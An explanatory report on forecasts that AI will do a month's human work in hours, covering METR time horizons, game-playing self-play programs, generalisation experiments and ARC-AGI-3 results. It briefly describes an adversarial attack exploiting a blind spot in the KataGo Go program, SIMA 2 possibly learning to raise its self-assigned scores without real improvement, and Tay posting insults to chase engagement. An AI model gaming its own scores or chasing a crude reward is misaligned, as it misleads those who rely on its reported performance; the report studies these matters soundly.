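# Will AI systems come to do months of human work in hours, across most kinds of work?

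## What exactly is being forecast?

In July 2025 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that by 2030, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may do in hours work that takes a person a month. The magazine's source was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR had timed skilled people on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and had given AI models the same tasks. Newer models could finish tasks that took people longer. If the length of the tasks that models can finish keeps growing as it has, it will reach a month around the end of the decade.

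METR's claim was narrower than the magazine's. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate "many software tasks that currently take humans a month", if the pattern on test tasks also holds for real software work. The prediction covers only software and doesn't specify how long the AI systems would take. In a footnote, they noted that they had tested models only on software and research tasks, though they thought a model good enough for month-long software jobs might be generally capable.

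The claim grew broader as people repeated it. According to Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025), one of the study's authors warned against naive extrapolation, but said that if the trend continued, AI could be taking on months-long projects by the early 2030s, and that eventually "you might not need human workers". Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a commentary on the paper, criticizes readers who went further and took it as confirmation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace most workers or at least most remote ones, would arrive within five years.

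Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher and one of the paper's authors, cautioned in the same magazine that AI systems must be more reliable to be useful on longer tasks. METR usually measures the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. That success rate may be good enough for a twenty-minute job, since a failed attempt wastes little time, but it usually isn't for a three-month job. Suppose such a job has sixty steps, about one for each working day, and every step has to come out right. With a 99% chance of success at each step, the whole job would succeed only 55% of the time. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave 98% as the lowest success rate at which some tasks become worth automating, those where reliability is critical and checking is hard. Reaching 98% on the whole job would require 99.97% at each step. This calculation is too pessimistic for systems that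 can find and fix their own mistakes, but longer jobs still require higher reliability at each step.

How long it takes to check the work matters as much as reliability. If a software test can check the work in a minute, a 50% success rate is no great obstacle, because users can rerun the system until an attempt passes. But an unreliable system may save no time if a person needs weeks to check each attempt.

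### Some terms

A *learning system* is a program whose skill comes from training on data or experience rather than from hand-written rules. To catch fraudulent insurance claims, a programmer could write rules, such as flagging any claim that arrives within a week of the policy's start. To build a learning system instead, the programmer would label the frauds among many thousands of old claims, then run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Often nobody can say afterwards what rules the program has learned.

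*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make whatever led to a high score more likely. In a game the rules supply the score, and in programming a software test can. A business plan or a piece of legal advice may have no check at all, or only one that arrives a year later. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers now use reinforcement learning on all major general-purpose models, and that the resulting advance has been greatest on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify.

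A *language model* is an AI system first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Predicting well takes a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, and because computer code is also text, it can program too. On its own, a language model only produces text in reply to text.

An *agent* is an AI model with tools, left to take many steps towards a goal. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* explains that a chatbot generates content when a user tells it to, while an agent can open files, connect to apps, browse the web and work on a project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent as a model plus a "scaffold", ordinary software that gives the model tools and manages a loop. The model proposes a step, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes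 the next step.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that lets researchers compare one system with another, or this year's models with last year's. Most benchmarks do not last long. Once models get nearly everything right, researchers can no longer use the scores to distinguish good models from very good ones, and someone has to build a harder test whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. METR tried to avoid this problem by rating every task in the same unit, the time it takes a person.

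### Length, speed and breadth

"A month's work in hours" combines three claims. *Length* is the claim that an AI system can complete jobs that require one or more work months of human work. *Speed* is the claim that it returns a usable result within hours. *Breadth* is the claim that it can do most kinds of work. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and METR's measurements are mainly about length.

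This report measures the length of a task in *human time*, the working time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *time horizon* is the human time of the tasks that an agent has a given chance of completing, 50% unless stated otherwise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the latest measurements. The horizon depends heavily on the chance of success required. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argued that requiring high reliability is enough to shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold.

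A work month is 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their target partly because new employees start to be useful to a firm after about that long. A system that can stay on a job for a month might therefore learn a firm's background knowledge as a new hire does, and move from self-contained tasks to ones that require that knowledge.

METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could work on them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already failed. Length becomes vague for the longest tasks, because most jobs that take people months involve other people, and none of METR's test tasks do. METR therefore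 sees no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager.

*Elapsed time* is the clock time from when someone gives the AI system a task until the result is fit to use, including checking and repair. *Speed-up* is the time the job takes people divided by the elapsed time with AI. Three work months are about 500 hours (3 × 167), so doing that work in five hours requires a speed-up of 100.

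The size of the speed-up depends on whether the three months are counted in working hours or calendar hours. Three calendar months, including nights and weekends, are nearly 2,200 hours, so counting them all would make the same five-hour result a speed-up of more than 400-fold, even though the work was done no faster. The five hours also have to include both the agent's running time and the time people spend on its output. If the agent runs for three hours, people have two left to read, test and correct work that would have taken one of them three months.

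METR says that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary so much with the agent's setup and the company that supplies the computing.

Suppose an insurance company wants new claims-handling software that would take a good programmer three months to write. An AI agent writes it over a weekend, but the code is sprawling and unfamiliar, and the staff need ten weeks to check and repair it before they trust it enough to use it. The project takes a little over ten weeks instead of thirteen, a speed-up of about 1.3. The agent has completed a task of the length being forecast, but the work was not sped up nearly as much as the forecast requires, and the agent lacks breadth because it can only program.

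The same company might instead use an agent that fixes small faults in the old software. In 36 seconds, it fixes and automatically tests a fault that would take a programmer an hour. That is the full hundredfold speedup, but the agent fails at anything bigger, so it has speed but not length. Or the company might buy an office assistant that drafts letters, sorts invoices, looks up case law, translates and plans the holiday roster. This assistant has breadth but neither speed nor length, because it never does more than a quarter of an hour's work at a time, and its output needs so much proofreading that the staff save almost no time.

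Breadth is the hardest part of the forecast to define. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) combines it with task length by defining AGI for a given length of time, such as a month. A system qualifies if it outperforms the majority of experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert gets that long per task. A one-month AGI would have to be good at founding a start-up, supervising large projects, becoming proficient in new fields, writing an operating system and making scientific discoveries. The word "cognitive" excludes manual labour, which seems sensible for a forecast about language models. The definition deliberately leaves out speed. It compares what people can do in a limited time with what an AI can do in any amount of time, using any number of copies.

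People disagree about whether hours are a fair common measure for different kinds of work. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether a single unit of time can cover tasks that are hard in such different ways as shovelling a canal across Mexico, factoring the first trillion digits of π and talking Vladimir Putin into ending the war in Ukraine.

A commenter on Ngo's post compared two tasks that each take a person about a month, summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original design work on a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The commenter thought language models might soon manage the summary but would never manage the lidar design without new algorithms, because the designer has to spend the month developing concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo granted that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, but expected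 the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise suppose. Much of the argument about breadth depends on which of them is right.

### What would count as a general trend

Most of the evidence on task length comes from benchmarks, and researchers prefer to build these from tasks that can be scored automatically. As METR points out, developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, and they train their models heavily on tasks of this kind. Models therefore get the most practice on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI raised a similar concern that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

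Much ordinary work looks different. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks in real workplaces are connected to other tasks and often require dealing with other people. Goals change during the work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it was any good. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the bias towards clearly defined tasks is strong enough to make the best-known forecasts overshoot.

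If that is right, another year of AI systems completing longer software tasks would add little to the case that they will speed up most kinds of work, even if progress were fast. Similar progress on work that can't be graded automatically, such as negotiating a contract or running a research programme whose value experts have to debate, would be much better evidence. It would be stronger still if the tasks came from a firm's normal workload rather than a list researchers designed for automatic grading, and if the measured times included checking the work.

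Evidence that checking time grows in proportion to the length of the job would count against the forecast speed-up. If checking the result takes people a tenth as long as doing the job themselves, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, even if the agent finishes instantly. For a hundredfold speed-up, checking and everything else together must take no more than a hundredth of the time people would need to do the job.

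Single cases are weak evidence for or against a forecast about most kinds of work. If an AI system does one month-long job in an afternoon, that shows it is possible, but the forecast depends on ordinary cases. Nor does a blunder on a five-minute errand refute the forecast, since METR already expects abilities to be uneven and thinks horizons across all economically valuable tasks will differ by several orders of magnitude. Such gaps can be consistent with a general trend. If the horizon in some trade is a hundred times shorter than in software, the trade is between six and seven doublings behind, and at two doublings a year it would reach today's software level in a little over three years. A large field of work would contradict the trend if its horizon stayed the same through several generations of models while the horizon for software kept growing.

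## How did game-playing programs learn in hours what took people centuries?

In December 2017, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that after four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program built on decades of work by programmers and grandmasters. Since AlphaZero so quickly surpassed what people had learned about chess over centuries, it may seem plausible that AI could do a month of office work in hours.

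The four hours are how long AlphaZero took to learn a skill, though, while the forecast is about how long an AI system takes to do a job it has already learned. The game results still matter for the forecast because developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too. Knowing why AlphaZero learned so fast helps in judging which kinds of work an AI system could learn the same way.

### From human games to self-play

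DeepMind began with Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so a computer cannot come close to checking every continuation. Chess programmers had handled this problem by writing rules for judging a position, such as a value for each piece. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules that worked for Go, so programs had to learn to judge positions from games.

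The first version, AlphaGo, learned from people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team trained a neural network, a program controlled by many adjustable numbers, on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network learned to predict the move a strong player had made, and was right 57% of the time. The team then had it play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it to win more often. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to predict human moves. AlphaGo defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Five months later, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1.

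AlphaGo Zero, the next version, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that it started from random moves and played itself 4.9 million times over three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee, which had trained for several months. At the end of the three days, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

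DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games for comparison. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

### The self-play loop

AlphaZero applies almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The method uses a neural network and a search.

The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, written **p**. It also returns a number *v* between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win. The network's adjustable numbers, written θ, start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

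The search looks ahead by following a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It runs the network there and includes the resulting *v* in the average value of every move along the line. At each step, it picks the move with the highest total of this average and a bonus. The bonus is large when the network gave the move a high probability, and shrinks each time the search tries the move. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising moves but eventually tries neglected ones too. In training, AlphaZero followed 800 such lines before every move, which in chess took about 40 milliseconds. The share of lines that began with each move gives a second set of probabilities, written **π**.

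These second probabilities are usually better than the first, because they reflect what happens several moves later. DeepMind rated a fully trained AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself this way, picking moves for both sides according to **π**. The rules then determine the result, *z*, which is again −1, 0 or +1. Every position from the game becomes a training example, labelled with its search probabilities and the final result. The training procedure adjusts θ to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs were from those labels:

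*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network gave a position 0.5 and the player went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25.

The term −**π**ᵀ log **p** compares the network's move probabilities with the search's. It multiplies the logarithm of each of the network's probabilities by the search's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. Suppose there are three legal moves, the network gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gave them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The term is then 1.19. If the network had matched the search exactly, the term would have been 0.64, the lowest value possible in this position.

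The last term, *c*‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the adjustable numbers, multiplied by a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It penalizes extreme values, which would let the network fit chance features of particular games.

After the adjustment, the network immediately proposes some of the moves that previously took 800 lines of search to find. In the next games, the search starts from these better proposals, so it gets further and produces better labels, and the cycle repeats. The program plays against itself, so its opponent stays evenly matched as it improves.

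*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) gives the full results. AlphaZero needed four hours of training to overtake the chess program Stockfish, two to overtake the champion shogi program Elmo, and 30 to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Those times come from quick games at one second per move. For the final matches, DeepMind allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. The fully trained AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish and lost 6, and it won 91% of its games against Elmo. DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for all three games and barely adjusted the settings, but had to train a separate network for each.

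### What the four hours contain

AlphaZero's full chess training lasted nine hours and comprised 44 million games. It passed Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so if the games came at a steady rate, it had played about 19 million by then. At an hour a game, two people playing nonstop would need about 2,150 years to do the same. At 167 hours a month, they would need about 9,400 years.

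Part of the speedup came from playing quickly. At 40 milliseconds per move, a game of 80 moves takes about three seconds, which is over a thousand times faster than a game that lasts an hour. The rest came from playing many games at once. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and used another 16 of a newer type to adjust the network. To fit 44 million three-second games into nine hours, DeepMind had to have more than 4,000 games in progress at any moment, or nearly one per chip. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do the first four hours' work. The computer scientist David McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, similarly estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about eight years of computing time to choose its moves, which fit into three days because roughly a thousand games ran in parallel.

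AlphaZero probably learned much less from each game than people do. DeepMind published some of AlphaGo Zero's games from different stages of training, and after three hours it was still capturing stones greedily, as human beginners do. Assuming a steady rate of play, it had played about 200,000 games by then, as many as a person playing ten games a day would finish in 55 years. It also took a long time to learn "ladders", simple capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons. The comparison is a little unfair, since human beginners have teachers and books, while AlphaGo Zero had to discover everything itself. But it shows that the program learned faster because it played faster. It went through millions of games in days, while people built up their knowledge of Go over thousands of years of playing at human speed.

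Trained programs also examine far more positions than people do when choosing a move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, put the number at hundreds for a grandmaster and tens of thousands for AlphaZero. Conventional chess programs examine tens of millions, so AlphaZero was selective for a chess program.

In a message to a computer Go mailing list, Hiroshi Yamashita pointed out that DeepMind's 2017 paper gave 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours, while the 2018 paper gave 140 million in 13 days. The chess and shogi figures are the same in both papers.

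### Slower games

Board games take unusually little computing power to simulate, since a computer only has to update a few dozen or a few hundred squares. Video games take more. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map that each team can see only in part, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, trained a program called OpenAI Five to play it. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions 2–0. The company then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though 29 teams beat it. OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game, because it could handle only 17 of the 117 characters.

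OpenAI Five also learned by self-play, but its training took 180 days spread over ten months. The simulator was actually slower than real life. OpenAI ran the games at about half normal speed because it could then run slightly more than twice as many at once, so all the compression came from parallel computing. The program learned from about two million frames of play every two seconds. At the game's 30 frames per second, that is about 90 years of Dota for each day of training and some 16,000 years in all. (If Berner and colleagues were counting the program's own steps, which each covered four frames, the total is four times larger.)

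More computing power sped up training, but less than proportionally. In tests on the early part of training, processing eight times as much data at once made learning only about 2.5 times as fast.

The ten months also included a lot of human work. OpenAI's engineers kept changing the program and the game's publisher kept changing the game, so more than twenty times the engineers had to transfer what the network had learned to a modified version. When they later trained a new program from scratch with everything in its final form, the training took two months and a fifth of the computing, and the new program beat the original in over 98% of games. The shorter run was possible only because of what they had learned from the long one. AlphaZero's four hours leave out the same kind of preparation, including the years DeepMind spent on AlphaGo.

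AI also needed human help to learn StarCraft II, a war game in which players build up an economy and an army while most of the map is hidden. In February 2018, Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* still listed it as a game in which AI could not match top players. By the following year, DeepMind's AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) why self-play from random moves would have failed. A player who has learned to fight with ground troops does worse at first when trying aircraft, and random experiments almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well. So DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, which alone put it above 84% of players.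 In a smaller experiment, the version with human data reached 1,540 points on an Elo-type scale where a program that never acts scores zero, while a version without human data reached only 149.

Plain self-play had another weakness in StarCraft. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, so a program that trains only to beat its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs for 44 days, including some that trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. No total is available for the amount of play in that final league, but the news site bit-tech quotes DeepMind as saying that in an earlier version, each program played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days.

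The table sets these amounts of play against the calendar. For board games it assumes an hour per game.

| Program | Calendar time | Play at human pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 5,000 years | 4,900,000 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 2,700 years | 2,000,000 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | 16,000 years | 450,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days | 560 years | 68,000 |
| OpenAI Five | 10 months | 16,000 years or more | 20,000 or more |
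| AlphaStar, early version | 14 days | up to 200 years per program | 5,200 |

The ratios depend on both the game and how many chips a company pays for, so small differences mean little. But differences in spending can't easily explain the gap between chess and Dota 2. For Dota 2, OpenAI used over a thousand graphics chips just to adjust the network, yet its ratio was hundreds of times lower than AlphaZero's in chess.

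### Which of these conditions does office work meet?

All of these programs learned under four favourable conditions. The games had known rules, and a computer could simulate them exactly and with little computation. Every game ended in a clear result. Losing did no harm, so the programs could try again millions of times.

Programs have mastered poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II even though these games hide information from the players, which once looked like a serious obstacle. Noam Brown, who helped to build a champion poker program, told Quanta Magazine that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information.

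AlphaZero's search relies on knowing the exact position that follows each move. Office work has rules too, such as tax codes and procurement procedures, but they rarely determine what happens next, so a company can't use them to work out exactly how a customer will respond to a price increase. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to play without being given the rules, but it still needed a simulator to practise in.

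The simulator is harder to replace. Chelsea Finn, who was training robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her own simulations taught a robot basic physics but not how to screw the cap on a bottle. Software is the main exception among office tasks, because code runs in training just as it will in use. For work with people, such as selling, developers could train a language model on customers played by another model, but what it learns may not work on real customers.

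Much office work has no clear result to score, and a crude score can be worse than none. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to engage people on Twitter. It came to post racist insults because they drew the most engagement, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

Scoring is even harder for long jobs. A Dota match involves about 20,000 decisions, and it is hard to tell from a single win or loss at the end which of them mattered. OpenAI added rewards during the match, such as for collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues found these important for successful training. Someone who knew the game had to choose them. For a three-month project, someone would have to decide what counts as progress in week two, and an agent would learn to produce whatever that person had chosen.

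Of the conditions that helped these programs learn so fast, the chance to retry freely may be the rarest in office work. A firm that could test a sales approach on a thousand real customers at a time, and learn the outcome within a week, would need more than 360 years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero made in its first four hours of training. Replaying old data in place of new attempts would not have helped OpenAI Five much. Early in training, using each piece of game data two or three times instead of once could halve its learning speed, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent at all.

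Some office tasks meet all four conditions. Fixing a software fault that an automatic test can detect is one, and reconciling two sets of accounts comes close. An agent can practise these on copies, thousands at a time, and a wrong attempt harms nobody. Negotiating with a supplier, hiring a manager or choosing which product to develop meets almost none of the conditions. A month-long job usually includes both kinds of task, and the agent has to do all of them.

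Language models, however, begin like AlphaStar, by learning from an enormous amount of human work rather than starting from random moves, and they may need far fewer attempts than AlphaZero did to become good at something new. How many fewer depends on how much of what they learn on one task carries over to another.

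## Did skill at games become general skill?

DeepMind used the same training method for AlphaZero in chess and Go, but trained a separate network from scratch for each game. The chess network can't even take a Go position as input, because it was built for a board of 64 squares. People who call AlphaZero general usually mean the method. A single network that plays many games would be general in a stronger sense. For office work, it matters most whether a network can do well at a game it never trained on, since workers rarely get exactly the same job twice.

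### A new network for every game

DeepMind's MuZero, announced in 2019, made the method more general because it didn't have to be given the rules. Instead, it learns to make the predictions used in its search, with three connected networks. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. The second takes that list and a possible move, and predicts the next list and the reward for the move. The third takes any of these lists and estimates which moves are promising and how the game will end, as AlphaZero's network did for real positions. The search can look many moves ahead by feeding each predicted list back into the second network.

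MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and also learned to play 57 Atari games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the 60 games.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, also learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. Experts had to readjust the training settings of most earlier programs for each new kind of task, but Hafner's team used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. DreamerV3 was the first program to mine diamonds in the building game Minecraft without learning from human play. Mining diamonds requires a long series of steps, such as making better and better tools. The fixed settings saved engineers' time, but the program still had to learn each task from scratch.

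For both programs, the researchers tested each network on the game it had trained on, so the results don't show how far performance would fall on a new game. Other experiments suggest it would fall a long way. In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a network on the Atari game Breakout. When they moved the player's paddle slightly higher on the screen, the network's score fell to almost nothing. DeepMind's SIMA team writes in *SIMA 2* (2025) that agents trained from scratch largely failed outside the settings they had trained in.

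Even with the game unchanged, a superhuman program can have large gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any person. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo without playing Go well. In the best-known version of the attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that these programs had never practised against, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

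A likely reason is that self-play covers only the positions that copies of the same program tend to reach. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but its opponent rarely had good reason to build such a ring.

The weakness has been hard to repair. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tried three defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of network. Some stopped the old attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. A high average score may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will do in a job such as negotiating, where the other side has a reason to look for weak spots.

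### One network for 604 tasks

In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, *A Generalist Agent*, 2022). The team converted text, images, button presses and joint movements into one format and trained Gato to predict the next item in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word.

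Gato learned mostly by imitating 63 million recorded attempts, the majority by specialist programs that had each learned one task through reinforcement learning. On more than 450 of its 604 tasks, it scored at least half as well as the specialist, counting random play as zero. It reached the average human score in 23 Atari games. An agent that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat human scores in 44, so at this size, training on many tasks seems to have made Gato somewhat less skilled. Gato was small, at 1.2 billion adjustable numbers, because it had to run fast enough to control a robot.

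According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, Gato needed further training on each new task because it could not take in enough at once to learn from a few examples. After this training, it usually did better than a network of the same design trained only on the new task, so some of its earlier learning carried over. The exception was Atari's boxing game, where Gato did worse than the network trained only on that game, and both were far behind a program built for the task.

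### Games the network had never seen

DeepMind next trained an agent to work out unfamiliar tasks for itself. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which trained in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task can have its own rules. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they might vanish and leave a purple cube. The agent can sometimes see what a rule does, but at other times it can see only that the rule exists.

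AdA gets several tries of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after each try, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can experiment in the early tries and apply what it found in the later ones. The training software kept picking tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA.

DeepMind then tested AdA on tasks it had not seen in training. AdA solved them within minutes, about as fast as people who had practised in the same world. Its network stayed fixed, and all the learning took place in its memory. But the new tasks had the same controls and the same kinds of objects and rules as the old ones, so the result is weak evidence of how AdA would do in unfamiliar worlds.

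DeepMind tested SIMA 2, released in 2025, on games that were entirely new to it. The agent is built on Gemini, Google's family of language models, which can also interpret images. The team trained a small Gemini model in ten virtual worlds, including seven commercial video games, first on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for its predecessor, SIMA 1, and 71% for people.

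The team kept ASKA, a Viking survival game, and a set of 50 types of Minecraft task out of SIMA 2's training. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. It completed at least some tasks in 26 of the Minecraft types, while SIMA 1 did so in two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders. But SIMA 2 did much worse than in familiar games. On one set of ASKA tasks, it initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter. The tasks differed from those behind the 65% figure, so comparing the two gives only a rough estimate of the drop.

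The new games were hard for people too. Players who had never tried them completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks on their first attempts. DeepMind counted only first attempts because people learned the game within two or three tasks and were no longer beginners. SIMA 2 had not practised Minecraft, but the game was not entirely new to it, because Gemini had learned from the large amount of writing about Minecraft on the web.

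SIMA 2 could then improve by practising in ASKA without human examples. One Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, SIMA 2 averaged above the pass mark of 50 on every task, and its overall average exceeded that of experienced players. The same model provided the scores for both training and evaluation, so the agent may have learned to get high scores without getting equally better at the tasks. But there was some independent evidence of progress, because when a person gave the instructions, the improved agent got much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

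### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the moves do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading AI model scored below 1%.

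Those scores are lower than they would be if the test only counted levels completed, because it measures how efficiently a player learns. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. At launch the most a level could earn was 100%, but by October, according to *VISTA* (2026), an AI that beat the human count could earn up to 115%. Only moves count, so a model can take any amount of time over each one. A high score therefore shows that a model needs little experience to learn a game, but not that it learns the game in little time.

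In the spring, models often failed because they treated the new games as old ones. The foundation studied 160 attempts by two leading models, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. One model treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its moves looking for the ball. Another identified early that one move rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but never inferred that it had to line up the bucket before pouring.

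By the end of the year such failures had largely disappeared. The table gives results from March, July (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*), September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and December (Faisal, 2026, in *ARC Prize 2026*).

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
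| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard one, it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it keeps its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the software condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, considers such settings fair if every customer can use them and they weren't developed for the test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he contrasts them with software that contains knowledge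 of the benchmark. With such software, an earlier Claude model scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. It wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it made up, then used those rules to plan. Like AdA, it learned the game within its memory while playing, but unlike AdA, it did not need earlier training in the same simulated world.

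Claude Opus 5 may have been trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. It was the first model in its line that Anthropic developed after the test's format became public, but nobody has shown that Anthropic trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

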